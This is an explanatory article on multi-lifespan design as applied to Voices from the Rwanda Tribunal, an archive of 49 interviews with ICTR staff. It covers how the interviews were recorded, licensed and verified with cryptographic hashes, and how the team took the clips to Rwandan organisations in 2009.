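# Multi-lifespan design and the Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal project

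## Why some information systems must outlast their designers

Multi-lifespan design is an approach to building information systems for problems that people are unlikely to resolve within one human lifetime, such as recovering from a genocide or regrowing an ancient forest. The information scientists Batya Friedman and Lisa Nathan proposed the approach in April 2010 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Their four-page paper, *Multi-lifespan information system design*, presented it as a research initiative for their colleagues to take up.

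Its main test case is Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, a public archive of 49 video interviews with people who worked at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the United Nations court that tried leaders of the 1994 genocide. Friedman's team recorded the interviews in the autumn of 2008, about a year and a half before the conference. In HCI for Peace's *Interview with Lisa Nathan* (2011), Nathan recalled how the project began. She was then a doctoral student under Friedman at the University of Washington, and the two went to a talk by Angeline Djampou, who directed the tribunal's libraries. Afterwards they described to Djampou an idea that was still "nascent", and she invited them to the court's seat in Arusha, Tanzania. The general scheme and the Rwandan project therefore developed together, and because the project helped to shape the scheme, it cannot serve as an independent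 test of it.

### The genocide and the courts

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the mass killing of the Tutsi minority. *Multi-lifespan Information System Design in the Aftermath of Genocide* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2010), a technical report on the team's first fieldwork in the country, states that approximately 800,000 people died in 100 days, including 90% of the resident Tutsi population. The hostility had a colonial history. Belgium, which took control in 1919, gave the Tutsi economic and political privileges, and cycles of violence and revenge followed independence in 1962. By the end of the genocide almost everyone in a country of 8 million was a victim, survivor, witness or perpetrator, or a relative of one.

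Rwanda could not try the suspects by ordinary means because an estimated 80% of the people who worked in its justice system had died or fled. Three systems of courts took up the work. The UN Security Council set up the ICTR in 1994 to prosecute those who had planned and organised the genocide; it closed in 2015. Rwanda's national courts took the remaining suspects, with estimates of their number ranging from tens of thousands to 3 million. By 1998, over 130,000 people were awaiting trial in overcrowded prisons, and trying them all would have taken more than 200 years. The government then built a third system of courts on gacaca, a traditional way of settling disputes in villages, and these courts tried a large number of the prisoners. Scholars call such measures transitional justice, which covers the courts, inquiries and other ways a society deals with past mass violence.

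### Value sensitive design

Friedman came to Rwanda having worked with others since the mid-1990s on value sensitive design, an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design of a technology, alongside reliability, efficiency and correctness. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. Designers using the approach alternate between conceptual work on the values at issue, empirical study of the people concerned, and technical study of the device.

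Two of its concepts recur throughout the Rwandan work. The first is the distinction between direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. A student who watches a tribunal interview online is a direct stakeholder, while a villager without internet access who hears about the interview from someone else is an indirect one. The second is the value tension, a conflict between values that a design must handle. Friedman and colleagues expected safety, free expression and the rule of law to conflict in Rwanda. Open argument teaches people to think for themselves, and so to resist orders like those that led to the killing. But attackers had murdered some gacaca witnesses within the previous year, and a 2008 law against "genocide ideology" had criminalized certain kinds of discussion.

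In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues add that the balance among a society's values may change over time, and that the tensions among those values shift with it. Designers can often ignore these changes in a three-year project, but not in one meant to span a century. They also can't interview all the stakeholders in the longer project, because many haven't been born yet. *About VSD*, the current overview of value sensitive design, describes multi-lifespan design as one of the approach's more recent developments.

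### The 2010 proposal

Friedman and Nathan opened their paper with a list of problems: genocide, HIV/AIDS, famine, deforestation, habitat destruction, species extinction and forced exodus. All of these involve widespread losses to people, other sentient beings or the natural world, and the losses are unlikely to be repaired within a lifetime, if ever. Yet designers of information systems worked in a field that considered a five-year-old device obsolete. Friedman and Nathan's central complaint was that design worked on a much shorter timescale than these problems.

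The authors sorted the problems into three classes by what makes them slow. Five years later, Friedman, Nathan and Yoo (2015) restated these classes in *Multi-Lifespan Information System Design*, a proposal for a workshop in Aarhus, Denmark.

One class of problems comes from the limits of the human psyche. Where neighbours have killed neighbours and parents have watched their children die, survivors may never fully heal or forgive those they hold responsible. If reconciliation happens, much of it will come through later generations, who are further removed from the killing.

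Another category consists of tears in the social fabric, the web of relations through which people care for one another, hand down knowledge and keep a community alive. After a natural or man-made event tears it, rebuilding has to wait until the population has settled and regenerated itself, which takes generations regardless of anyone's state of mind. Of the problems on the opening list, HIV/AIDS and forced exodus fit most naturally here.

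The last class covers natural processes that take longer than a human lifetime. An old-growth forest may need hundreds of years to re-establish itself, and an endangered species with long pregnancies and few young recovers slowly even when fully protected. The paper's example of a useful information system is a climate simulation, which people would consult as the solution unfolds.

The classes overlap. Genocide harms people and also wrecks institutions, as Rwanda's loss of lawyers and judges shows. Climate change involves both the slowness of nature and the limits of the mind. *The Limits of Time* (2026), a review of how computing research treats time, includes work on how hard people find it to grasp climate change's long-term effects. Designers using the scheme should probably treat the classes as causes of delay, several of which can act on one problem.

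Friedman and Nathan then named five opportunities for information systems, and the Rwandan project gives the best idea of what they can mean. One is preserving knowledge. When a tribunal closes, its judges, investigators and interpreters scatter, and much of what they learned about trying a genocide is lost unless someone records it. Such a record can also support social structures, the second opportunity, for instance by helping lawyers rebuild a national justice system. Another is to support both remembering and forgetting, which conflict. The team asked whether technical features could help people harmed by the genocide live with the past while guarding against those who would rewrite it. Trust, security and privacy, also on the list, are harder to promise when nobody knows who will govern the country, or run the system, in forty years. The last is inclusivity and access, which in Rwanda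 meant supporting at least three languages (Kinyarwanda, English and French) and reaching a large public that had radios but no computers. The 2017 survey's short summary of multi-lifespan design leaves out trust, security and privacy, perhaps because value sensitive design treats them as concerns for projects of any length.

Such systems also face three challenges. First, conditions change as governments fall, laws are revised and file formats become obsolete. Second, the work has to pass from one generation to the next, a process called "passing the baton", so a system needs people to take it over as well as people to use it. Third, morale is hard to sustain because the people who do the work may not live to see whether it succeeded. Nathan said in the 2011 interview that such a project is much easier to criticise than to feel one has made progress on.

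### Planning for five years and for a hundred

Friedman's team expects the material in Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal to interest people "now and a hundred years from now", according to the project's web page, *Multi-lifespan Information System Design*. A designer who set out in 2008 to build an archive of testimony about the genocide, and planned for five years, would ask who is going to use it, on what equipment, in which languages, and whether those people are satisfied when the money runs out. These are sensible questions, and Friedman's team asked most of them, but several of the answers change over a hundred years.

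If few survivors will ever heal completely, those with the most to gain from the archive may be their children and grandchildren. The designer therefore has to serve people who have no memory of 1994 and will bring questions that no one now thinks to ask. The technology will change too. In 2009 radio reached more Rwandans than any other medium, mobile phones were common in town and country, villages had hardly any internet access, and a national fibre-optic network was about a year from completion. A designer planning for five years would pick the best of these and build for it. A designer planning for longer has to treat them all as temporary, keep the recordings separate from any one means of delivery, and assume that successors will replace everything else several times.

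The project differed most sharply from common research practice in how it handled consent. Researchers usually ask each participant to sign a form, which they keep on file. Friedman and colleagues worried that after a change of regime, a future political movement could use such a file to hold a person's participation against them. For their fieldwork in Rwanda in the summer of 2009, they therefore took consent orally and left no paper trail. Participants who wished to appear in photographs or be identified in some other way gave written consent after a specific warning about future risks. The missing paperwork protects participants, but it also leaves later historians without a full record of who helped shape the project. Multi-lifespan design asks designers to serve both safety and the preservation of knowledge. The two conflicted here, and the team understandably chose safety.

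A system meant to outlast its designers must also cope with political change, whereas a five-year project can be designed for current law. Many of the Rwandans the team had in mind feared widespread violence whenever President Paul Kagame left office, and the genocide ideology law was new. A design that suited Rwanda in 2009 might become more restrictive than necessary under a freer government or dangerous under a harsher one. The team's response, as it later reported to its funder, was to develop principles and policies for re-examining the design periodically as conditions changed.

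It is hard to tell whether this kind of design works, because the results that matter lie decades away and no one can run a controlled experiment on the reconciliation of a whole society. Friedman and colleagues relied instead on near-term signs: how many kinds of organisation were willing to engage with the interviews, whether people found uses the designers had not foreseen, whether they wanted to continue after the team left, how far the material spread across languages and regions, and whether Rwandans took steps of their own to obtain copies. These signs are reasonable to track, but they all measure uptake, which can be high even if a society becomes no more reconciled.

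Finally, someone must look after the system. Nathan described the people who continue to evaluate and improve it as stewards, and said that one of her deepest wishes was for more Rwandans to join them. Research funding does little to support this work. Nathan said that most projects in the field last between two and five years, and that funding follows the same schedule. Friedman's team had a hundred-year aim, but Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a $300,000 National Science Foundation award for a project that ran only from August 2011 to July 2014.

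### What the framing adds

Archivists have always kept records for people not yet born, and concern about preserving digital records also predates 2010. *Time, bits, and nickel* (2024), a paper on digital and analogue continuity, describes a conference in Los Angeles in February 1998 where two Getty institutes and the Long Now Foundation discussed digital preservation. The foundation thinks on a much longer scale than a century, and is building a clock to run for 10,000 years.

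Friedman and Nathan begin with a harm and ask what people will need from an information system for as long as the harm lasts, whereas an archivist typically begins with records and asks how to keep them intact and intelligible. In Friedman and Nathan's approach, keeping records is one task among several, so a system that preserved every file perfectly could still fail. The difference is small, though, because recordkeeping researchers have moved in the same direction, and one of their projects closely resembles multi-lifespan design. *Recordkeeping and Relationships*, by Rolan, Phan and Evans, describes 18 months of workshops with a core group of eight academic and community researchers, who prototyped a system through which people with childhood experience of child protection could take part in their own records and exercise rights over them, across "generational timescales".

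Multi-lifespan design differs from other long-term approaches. In 2001, Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström described "slow technology", which they meant to encourage reflection. They were concerned with the pace of use, and a slow device may be used by only one person and not outlast them. Friedman and Yoo nonetheless drew on that literature in *Pause* (2017), where they argued that designers should sometimes stop and wait. Collapse informatics, which Tomlinson and colleagues set out in *Collapse Informatics and Practice*, means building systems while resources are plentiful for use in a future when they are scarce. Its designers prepare for a disaster that may never come, whereas in Rwanda the disaster had already happened and it was unclear how long its effects would last.

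The gap that Friedman and Nathan pointed to in 2010 persists. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a review of future-oriented research in human-computer interaction, found only a few papers that considered the long term in any detail. Vague mentions of "the long term" were far more common, and even concrete horizons of five or ten years seldom appeared. This can be read as vindicating their complaint, but it also suggests that their proposal has not changed habits in the field at large.

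Any attempt to design for later generations faces the moral objection that designers build their own values into what they make. *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* (2024), a critique of design that claims to serve humanity in the long run, warns that poor values could become locked in for the distant future. It also faults those who hope to lock in good values when they could try to avoid lock-in altogether. The critique does not single out Friedman and Nathan, who can reply that they want systems that later users can adapt. That reply answers only part of the objection, because the team's choice to interview the staff of an international court was made for all future users. Later stewards of the Rwandan archive can change the software, categories and access rules, but they cannot go back to 2008 to interview other people or ask different questions.

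Another difficulty with the definition is that calling a problem multi-lifespan means predicting that people will not solve it in time, and such predictions can be wrong. In 1998, Rwanda's backlog of genocide trials looked as if it would take 200 years to clear. The government then changed the procedure, and the gacaca courts dealt with a large part of it. The estimate had been based on the capacity of one kind of court, so it was a poor guide to how long justice had to take. Forecasts about forests are firmer, since foresters can measure how fast trees grow. The claim about survivors falls somewhere in between. No government can reform the human psyche by decree, but Friedman and Nathan offered only a judgement about what seems realistic, without data on how people recover. The organisers of the 2015 workshop still listed "How do we know a multi-lifespan problem when we see one?" as an open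 question.

A designer may not need to predict confidently how long a problem will last. Planning for a century takes some extra care over consent, formats and succession, even if the problem ends sooner than expected. But a designer who plans for five years may lose things that no one can recover if the problem lasts longer, such as the testimony of court staff who have since died. This difference in risk seems a better defence of the approach than the three classes, and it holds even when the forecast is uncertain. It does not justify unlimited expense, and it gives little guidance on how to divide money between people who need help now and people who will need it later.

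In 2015 Friedman and colleagues called their first statement of the idea "brief, suggestive and untried". The first two adjectives are fair to a four-page paper, but "untried" needs qualifying. By the time Friedman and Nathan presented the paper in Atlanta, the team had recorded its interviews and spent part of a summer working with Rwandan organisations. Its technical report of January 2010 had already described that work as a preliminary proof of concept. The work covered only the first year or two of a plan meant to run for generations.

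## How the interviews were recorded, released and authenticated

After Djampou's invitation, Friedman and Nathan travelled to Arusha, where court officials liked their idea and asked them to come back and begin. Nathan told HCI for Peace that long discussions followed in Seattle with people from information design, international law and film. These talks led to a ten-person team that included professional cinematographers and several lawyers, among them Robert Utter, a former chief justice of Washington State's supreme court. The team worked in Arusha and Rwanda from 29 September to 7 November 2008 and recorded 49 interviews. Friedman and colleagues give the total length as 70 to 80 hours of video.

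The tribunal was preparing to close. According to the University of Washington's *Witnesses to genocide* (2009), nobody had ever gathered the recollections of a war crimes court's staff while the court was still operating. The Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal home page names 47 of the participants: sixteen administrators, seven judges, five prosecutors, five members of defence teams, four interpreters and translators, three investigators, two detention officers and five others, including Djampou.

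The tribunal let the team recruit its personnel as interviewees, set no limits on the questions and did not ask to see the results. Neither the tribunal nor the UN paid for the work. Interviewees could review their own recordings, and one asked the team to seal an interview until the court closed. The team had a good deal of freedom, but it needed the court's permission to recruit, most interviewees still worked there, and the team asked them not to disclose confidential information.

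An information scientist and a lawyer or judge typically conducted each interview together. They asked where the person had been in the spring of 1994, how they had come to work at the court, and what people setting up a future tribunal should know. The team asked the last question with later viewers in mind, a departure from ordinary oral history's focus on the past.

### A prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a spokesperson

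Charles Adeogun-Phillips, a British-Nigerian prosecutor, had been with the tribunal for more than ten years. In the *Official Transcript* of his interview, he describes preparing the case against Mikaeli Muhimana, in which a woman was to testify that she had seen others raped. He asked her how she alone of the four women in the room had escaped. She asked one of his Rwandan colleagues whether she could trust him, then said she too was a victim. She had never told her husband and believed the marriage would have ended if she had. The court could conceal her name, but Adeogun-Phillips was unwilling to risk her husband finding out, so he dropped her as a witness, and none of this appears in the judgment.

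Charles Taku, a Cameroonian defence lawyer, used his interview to attack the prosecution. Friedman asked what checks he would build into future tribunals. In the *Official Transcript*, Taku proposes a body to hold the prosecutor to account, because he believes the prosecutor used independence as an excuse not to indict members of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), the movement that defeated the genocidal government and has ruled Rwanda since. Taku said that this had made the tribunal a "victors' court", and that Hutu refugees who felt denied justice might take up arms again. Adeogun-Phillips, who had led the tribunal's investigation of the RPF for 18 months, had a similar fear. In 2007 and 2008 he met exiles who, he sensed, wanted revenge and were passing that desire on to their children.

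Roland Amoussouga, the tribunal's spokesperson, had been among the early UN investigators in Rwanda. His *Official Transcript* includes much practical advice from that time. Investigators had to count the dead by their heads, because they could not expect to recover whole bodies. They had too few cars and no mental preparation. Amoussouga wanted the UN to keep a register of experienced people, whom he called "humanitarian firefighters", and to turn what they knew into training manuals. He complained that the UN had no consistent way of preserving such experience and so repeated its mistakes. The interview recording has a gap of about 17 minutes, at least partly because of corrupted digital files, according to the transcript.

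### From a few clips to the whole collection

The team held its first large public showing in Seattle on 27 January 2009 and released a few short clips that year. By about 2011, the University of Washington reported, viewers could stream or download 21 of the 49 interviews from a site that Trond Nilsen, a doctoral student, had rebuilt. Visitors could also use tools on the site to tag and clip the videos.

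The team released the remaining interviews under its National Science Foundation grant of 2011 to 2014. In its project report on Grantome, it states that it released "the entire collection online" during the grant. One interviewee had asked for their interview to be sealed until the tribunal closed, which did not happen until December 2015, so either that person agreed to an earlier release or the online collection was not quite complete. Gallagher Law Library's *Voices from Rwanda Tribunal* (2015) also listed all 49 interviews as public in February 2015, with searchable transcripts expected that spring.

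The project releases its material under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. According to its information page, anyone may copy, share and adapt the material, provided they credit the project and do not imply that it endorses them. The team hoped for documentaries, textbooks, plays and a handbook for future tribunals. The open licence widens access but makes interviewees somewhat less safe, because it can't be withdrawn from people who already hold copies. If a future government makes an interviewee regret having spoken, they have little recourse.

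The team released less material in Kinyarwanda than it had hoped. It recorded the interviews in English and French, the tribunal's official languages, with about half a dozen in French. It promised to subtitle or dub material in Kinyarwanda "whenever possible", and hoped eventually to offer everything in all three languages. Translating the whole collection would have been too expensive and taken too long, so for the 2009 trip to Rwanda the team subtitled 11 clips in Kinyarwanda. In about 2011 the university still described only a small number of such clips. A Rwandan who speaks only Kinyarwanda can therefore follow very little of the collection. The team did more to help people with slow internet connections. For example, the page for *Straton Musonera*, one of the Rwandan interviewees, offers an audio file, two video formats and a transcript.

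The University of Washington Libraries keep the original digital recordings in their Special Collections, and the university's Information School runs the public site. Friedman and colleagues list two archivists on the project team, but their list of publications stops at 2017, so the team list may be out of date. In 2009 the team began talks about archiving the collection at the National University of Rwanda. A second full archive there would be important because the originals and the public site both depend on one American university.

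### How a viewer checks a copy

Recordings that can be copied freely are easier to forge. Someone could cut a judge's statement short, or change a word, and pass the result off as the original. Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher, joined the project to guard against this. *A Tool to Verify Digital Records, Even as Technology Shifts*, a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department, credits Kohno and two doctoral students, Alexei Czeskis and Karl Koscher, with a critical part in the technical work.

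Their method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Hughes describes the useful properties of hashes in an article on verifying partly redacted images. The string has a fixed length, however long the file is, and the same file always produces the same string. Changing even one bit, the smallest unit of data, produces a very different string. The calculation needs no secret key, so anyone can repeat it.

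The project has published a technical report, *Integrity Verification Architecture* (27 March 2009), a manifest dated 27 September 2010, and a single public hash value. The value has 128 hexadecimal characters, which encode 512 bits. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the team used SHA-2, a family of hash algorithms. *Digital signatures on a large scale* (2009), a post about the newspaper's story on the blog Staring at Empty Pages, inferred that the algorithm was probably SHA-512. The value's length is consistent with SHA-512 but doesn't confirm it, since other algorithms also produce 512 bits.

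The security team calculated a separate hash for each interview, and the project's website leaves the exact structure of the system to the technical report. Archives that publish a manifest and one public value commonly arrange them in two layers. The manifest lists the hash of every file, and the public value is the hash of the manifest. Under that arrangement, a viewer would check a copy like this:

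1. Download the manifest and calculate its hash.
2. Compare the result with the public value, preferably as printed or stored somewhere other than the project's own site.
3. Calculate the hash of the video.
4. Find the video's entry in the manifest and compare the two strings.

The advantage of two layers is that one string, short enough to print in a book, protects the hashes of the whole collection.

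Suppose that a student in Kigali receives the video of Taku's interview from a friend on a memory stick, under a different file name. The name isn't part of the file's contents, so the student's computer produces the same 128 characters that the manifest lists, and the copy passes the check.

If one bit flipped, making a single dot in one frame slightly brighter, nobody would notice it on screen, but the new string might begin with c04a. It would match the manifest in only about 8 of the 128 places, as expected by chance, because each place has 16 possible characters. A forger who replaced Taku's whole answer would produce about the same number of mismatches, so the number doesn't show how serious the change is.

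Finally, if a teacher adds Kinyarwanda subtitles to the picture or shrinks the video to fit on a phone, the copy fails the check just as the forgery does, even though every word Taku spoke is intact. The project wanted Rwandans to translate and adapt its material, but the people who most need a subtitled or smaller copy can't check it. Two partial remedies are to put subtitles in a separate file, which leaves the video unchanged, and to have the archive calculate hashes for its own compressed versions. But a manifest from 2010 can cover only files that existed then, so any version the archive makes later needs a new manifest and, under the two-layer arrangement, a new public value.

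### What a match proves

A match shows that the viewer's copy is identical, bit for bit, to a file the project hashed. With a sound 512-bit algorithm, finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2^512 attempts, far beyond any computer. A match doesn't show that the file is what the camera recorded, that the recording is complete, or that the speaker told the truth. A perfect copy of Amoussouga's interview, for example, still has its 17-minute gap. The newspaper story, which History News Network excerpted, attributed to the researchers the overstated claim that the authenticity of digital documents could now be "indisputably proved".

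The result also depends on the hashes being genuine. In February 2009, a specialist in electronic notarisation asked on a mailing list of OASIS, a standards body, how the project protected its hashes, and described a protocol that encrypts them. An intruder who controlled the project's website could replace a video, the manifest and the public value together, and every check would pass. One defence is a digital signature, which, as the National Academies explain, uses a key to show where a record came from as well as whether it has changed.

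Digital signatures become harder to trust over time, though. *Digital signatures on a large scale* points out that the companies that certify keys come and go, and that thieves may obtain the keys. A plain hash has no key to steal and no certificate to expire. It needs only enough independent people and libraries to keep its 128 characters, so it seems more likely to remain useful for a century, provided somebody arranges for them to do so.

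Hash algorithms also become less secure over time, and the team designed the system so that a stronger one could replace SHA-2. An archivist has to check each file against the old hash and calculate the new one while the old algorithm is still secure. Once someone can forge the old hashes, a match no longer shows that the file is the original. The system therefore needs a steward who follows cryptography and replaces the algorithm before it becomes insecure, perhaps several times in a hundred years.

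### The objection from the camera

On the day of the first release, the cryptographer Ian Grigg, writing as "iang", published a sceptical response, Financial Cryptography's *Canonical Hashes over video?* (2009). Grigg had earlier used hashes to fix the text of contracts, but this worked only after he reduced every contract to plain text in one standard form, so that stray spaces and line breaks could not change the hash. Video has no such form because people routinely edit and compress it. The newspaper story had quoted the information scientist Michael Lesk on the same difficulty. He said an archive must also show that the original hash is still meaningful after the format changes.

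Grigg also argued that proof has to start at the camera. The newspaper reported that the 49 interviews took up five gigabytes, which he took to be about 20 minutes of raw video, and he concluded that the team was already working with processed files. Five gigabytes for 70 hours of interviews is about 70 megabytes an hour, a rate more typical of music than of video, so either the newspaper's figure was wrong or it described heavily compressed copies. Grigg wanted cameras that would produce proof of what they recorded as they recorded it, and a common standard for checking that proof. Without these, he thought, courts would treat the system as a magic box, trusting or ignoring it as it suited them.

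He was right that the hashes can't reveal changes made to a file before the team calculated them. The current manifest dates from almost two years after the last interview. For the time before that, a viewer has to trust the team and the university.

Newer technology comes closer to what Grigg wanted. Several camera makers now support C2PA, a standard under which a device signs a record of what it captured and editing software adds a signed entry for each later change. A subtitled copy can therefore include a record of how it was changed. Researchers have also developed hashes computed from a video's images and sound, which still match after a video is recompressed but can detect an altered passage of a few seconds. These methods address the complaint about formats better than anything in the 2009 design, though content hashes measure similarity and can't prove that two videos are identical.

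Even when a camera signs its recordings, people still have to trust somebody. Ampex's *Video Attestation for Evidentiary Purposes* (2026), a paper from a maker of recording equipment, notes that the custodian of evidence in criminal cases is generally also the prosecutor, which makes people doubt that a video is unmodified. The Rwandan collection is less open to this doubt because a university library holds it, rather than the court. Signing at the camera also cannot help with old recordings. In Starling Lab's *Creating the First Cryptographic Archive for a War Crimes Investigation*, the team used a phone to hash and sign digitised photographs decades after Ron Haviv took them on film. They recorded Haviv identifying the original slide to connect the files to it.

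Friedman's team could do the same, which would be a good answer to Grigg's argument that contracts work because a signatory can read the text and confirm it. The people in the tribunal interviews can watch themselves and confirm what they said, and the interviewers and cinematographers can vouch for the rest. But Utter, who questioned Adeogun-Phillips alongside Nathan, died in the autumn of 2014, and the other participants' statements will be impossible to obtain after they die. For now, the team could record a statement from each surviving participant at little cost and hash it with the interviews.

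### Whose voices are missing

A genuine recording can still give a partial account. The project's catalogue, *The Collection*, lists each interviewee's country. Of the 38 administrators, defence staff, detention officers, interpreters, investigators and judges interviewed, only three come from Rwanda: the information officers Innocent Kamanzi and Straton Musonera, and the defence lawyer Claver Sindayigaya. None of the judges, investigators or interpreters does. This partly reflects who worked at the court. Adeogun-Phillips recalled that investigators at first worked without Rwandan colleagues because the tribunal could not tell who had been on which side, and he came to regret it. He also said his Rwandan friends often had no idea what was happening in Arusha.

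Witnesses, survivors and defendants are absent because the team set out to interview people who worked in the legal process. The project's website refers viewers to survivor testimony at the Kigali Genocide Memorial Centre, Voices of Rwanda and the Shoah Foundation, and to the gacaca records that a Rwandan commission held. Those collections fill much of the gap, but they don't necessarily show how the tribunal's choices looked to the people they affected. The project recorded Adeogun-Phillips's reasons for dropping the woman in the Muhimana case but has nothing from her, so viewers can't tell whether she was relieved or had wanted to testify.

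There is nonetheless a good case for interviewing court staff. Nigel Eltringham's *Genocide Never Sleeps* (2019) argues that scholars have relied too heavily on judgments and transcripts, which record only part of what happened between people in the courtroom. The staff can describe some of what those texts leave out. They also did not simply defend the tribunal. Like Taku, the defence lawyers Philippe Larochelle and Beth Lyons criticised its failure to pursue the RPF. According to the catalogue, Lyons said that she had found no evidence that the tribunal's defendants had planned a genocide, a position close to what Rwanda's genocide ideology law forbids.

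The judges Dennis Byron and Emile Short, by contrast, spoke of the tribunal's role in creating a factual record of events. Historians have been more cautious about that role. Eltringham (2009), in *We are not a Truth Commission*, wrote of "fragmented narratives" at the tribunal. Justice Info's *How the UN tribunal for Rwanda shaped the genocide narrative* (2024), an interview with the historian Lucy Gaynor, discusses the court's influence on how people understand the genocide. Humanity's *Archives of Knowledge*, an essay on the tribunal's official archive, examines who controls such records and to what ends. The 2008 interviews give researchers a source outside the UN's control, though outsiders designed them and a university in Seattle controls them.

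The tribunal later commissioned interviews of its own. In November 2014 it launched a legacy website and a tribute video under the title "20 Years Challenging Impunity". Around that time, interviewers recorded its president, prosecutor and registrar for the court's twentieth anniversary. They made most of the remaining recordings at the closing ceremonies in Arusha in December 2015. Voices of the Tribunal, the site that holds them, describes the set as a companion to the 2008 project and uses the same kind of open licence. It states that the opinions are the speakers' own, but the court's legacy committee commissioned the work, and a closing ceremony does not encourage people to dwell on failure. In 2008, by contrast, an outside team conducted the interviews while the speakers' trials were still under way.

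The two sets are most useful together. Byron and Hassan Jallow, the chief prosecutor, appear in both, so a historian can compare what each said while the court was operating with what he said around its end. Voices of the Tribunal also includes an interview with Florida Kabasinga, a Rwandan lawyer whom Adeogun-Phillips described in 2008 as the colleague who held the hands of frightened witnesses for hours until they could talk.

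## How the interviews were used in Rwanda

Friedman's team worked in Rwanda from 16 July to 17 August 2009 to find out whether anyone there wanted the interviews. Nine of its ten members went, including designers, lawyers, cinematographers and a student intern. Western legal scholars were already eager for the interviews. Friedman and colleagues wrote in their report on the fieldwork that if Rwandans had no use for them, the team might as well go home and work for the scholars instead.

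The project team had reason to expect a refusal. Many Rwandans felt that the tribunal had little to do with justice in their country. It sat abroad, and they heard almost nothing about its work. It had spent large sums that could have improved conditions in Rwanda, and it had kept Rwanda's own courts from trying the worst perpetrators. Many of the team's meetings began with the hosts describing their disappointment with the tribunal.

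### Offering the material

The team gradually settled on a five-step format for these meetings. First, it tried to send a designer or information scientist together with a specialist in law or human rights, so that it could answer questions about both the technology and the court. Second, the visitors asked their hosts to describe their organisation, its goals and its difficulties. Third, they explained that neither the tribunal nor the UN had paid for or approved the interviews, and they took care not to defend the court. Fourth, they showed a short clip, usually of a lead prosecutor, probably Adeogun-Phillips, discussing the ethics of prosecuting a rape after the victim has remarried and perhaps had children. Fifth, they asked whether the hosts could see any use for the material.

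The great majority said yes, sometimes to their own surprise. The order probably helped, since people who had just complained about a remote institution then saw one of its lawyers struggling with a decision. It also makes the answers harder to interpret, because the hosts had already watched one of the most affecting moments in the collection, chosen by the people asking the question, and saying yes required nothing of them.

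Friedman and colleagues name eleven organisations they spoke with, including the Supreme Court, the National Unity and Reconciliation Commission, the national university, the genocide memorial in Kigali and several charities. They chose a wide range partly so that nobody would associate them with one side.

### Eleven clips in four forms

The 11 clips that the team had subtitled in Kinyarwanda covered justice and reconciliation, the prosecution of rape as genocide, the evidence that a genocide took place, and the personal stories of the court's staff. The team brought them in four working prototypes:

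- a DVD with English sound and Kinyarwanda subtitles;
- a website on a local server, with the same subtitled clips and a space where anyone could post comments without review;
- an audio service, in English, that sent a clip to a mobile phone in reply to a text message;
- printed quote cards with the speaker's photograph and exact words, in Kinyarwanda on one side and English on the other.

The team borrowed the tactic of showing several prototypes from design firms such as IDEO. People who see several possible solutions are less likely to assume that one of them is right, and more likely to suggest a new one. The quote cards were also meant to make villagers without internet access direct rather than indirect stakeholders, since they could use a card without electricity. But all the Kinyarwanda in the four prototypes was written, and the only spoken language was English, so villagers who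 spoke only Kinyarwanda and could not read could use none of them.

To protect participants, the team took consent orally, so that no later regime could use signed forms against them. It also worked with its university's ethics board to replace fixed scripts with three principles: inform people, keep weighing harms against benefits, and obtain consent. Participants helped decide which places and times were safe. This approach was sensible for researchers who admitted that they did not know the country well, though it left much to their judgement on the spot.

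### The law of 2008

The greatest legal danger came from the genocide ideology law, *Law N°18/2008*, which the Government of Rwanda (2008) published in mid-October 2008, while the team was recording its interviews. The law defined genocide ideology as thoughts, shown in conduct, speech or documents, that aim at exterminating people or inciting others to do so. Its list of the forms this could take was much looser and included mocking, "laughing at one's misfortune" and "stirring up ill feelings".

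A conviction carried 10 to 25 years in prison, or 20 to 25 for spreading the ideology in public. Courts could dissolve an association that broke the law. Children between 12 and 18 faced half the basic adult sentence, and a teacher who helped instil the ideology in a child faced 15 to 25 years.

The government had grounds for restricting speech, since a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Milles Collines, had helped incite the killing. Amnesty International accepted that prohibiting hate speech was a legitimate aim but called the Rwandan laws "vague and sweeping". In a 2012 passage quoted in Rwanda Today's *Why laws on genocide ideology were separated and amended*, Amnesty wrote that most Rwandans "take the safe option of staying silent". Anyone who invited Rwandans to discuss the tribunal was therefore asking them to take a risk.

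### The film workshop

Never Again Rwanda, a charity founded in 2002, supported youth clubs in more than 23 secondary schools. Before running a film workshop with some club members, the team spent most of a planning meeting with the charity's staff discussing subjects that might cause trouble. One was the "double genocide" claim that Hutus as well as Tutsis were victims of genocide. The staff did not know the students' family histories, so nobody could predict who would find a topic painful.

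They discussed two techniques that other researchers had developed for teaching history in Rwanda. Teachers can approach a subject through another country, for example by discussing how the media turned people against each other in Weimar Germany. They can also assign the positions in a debate, so that nobody can assume students believe what they argue. Assigning positions offered some protection against a law under which a convicted sixteen-year-old student could go to prison for at least five years.

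The workshop began on 20 July with ten students aged 16 to 18, four girls and six boys, from five clubs. They watched tribunal clips and learned about international justice, brainstorming and basic film-making. After a week they split into two groups, and each group planned, shot and edited a film of 8 to 12 minutes on justice in Rwanda. The films premiered at the US embassy on 8 August.

The students went beyond watching the interviews and made something of their own from them. But they all spoke English and already belonged to peace-building clubs, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other young Rwandans would respond.

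### The session in Goma

Hope After Rape, a Rwandan charity, worked with victims of sexual violence and their counsellors. When its national coordinator saw the prosecutor's clip, he immediately said he could use it to train counsellors. Within five days he had travelled on his own initiative to Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. There he got permission from the mayor and the provincial governor to hold a two-day workshop with local victims of the war. He then asked the team to help, and the ethics board in Seattle approved the change of plan within 36 hours.

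One team member attended a gathering of between 50 and 60 women and men, all recent victims of rape, in a church with a tin roof and a dirt floor. The youngest were about eight years old. They crowded around a small laptop powered by a generator to watch interview clips while an interpreter translated. Afterward, the coordinator led a discussion and encouraged them to tell their own stories. The *Contributions* page on the project's website also describes the event but dates it 18 August, while the team's report gives 16 and 17 August.

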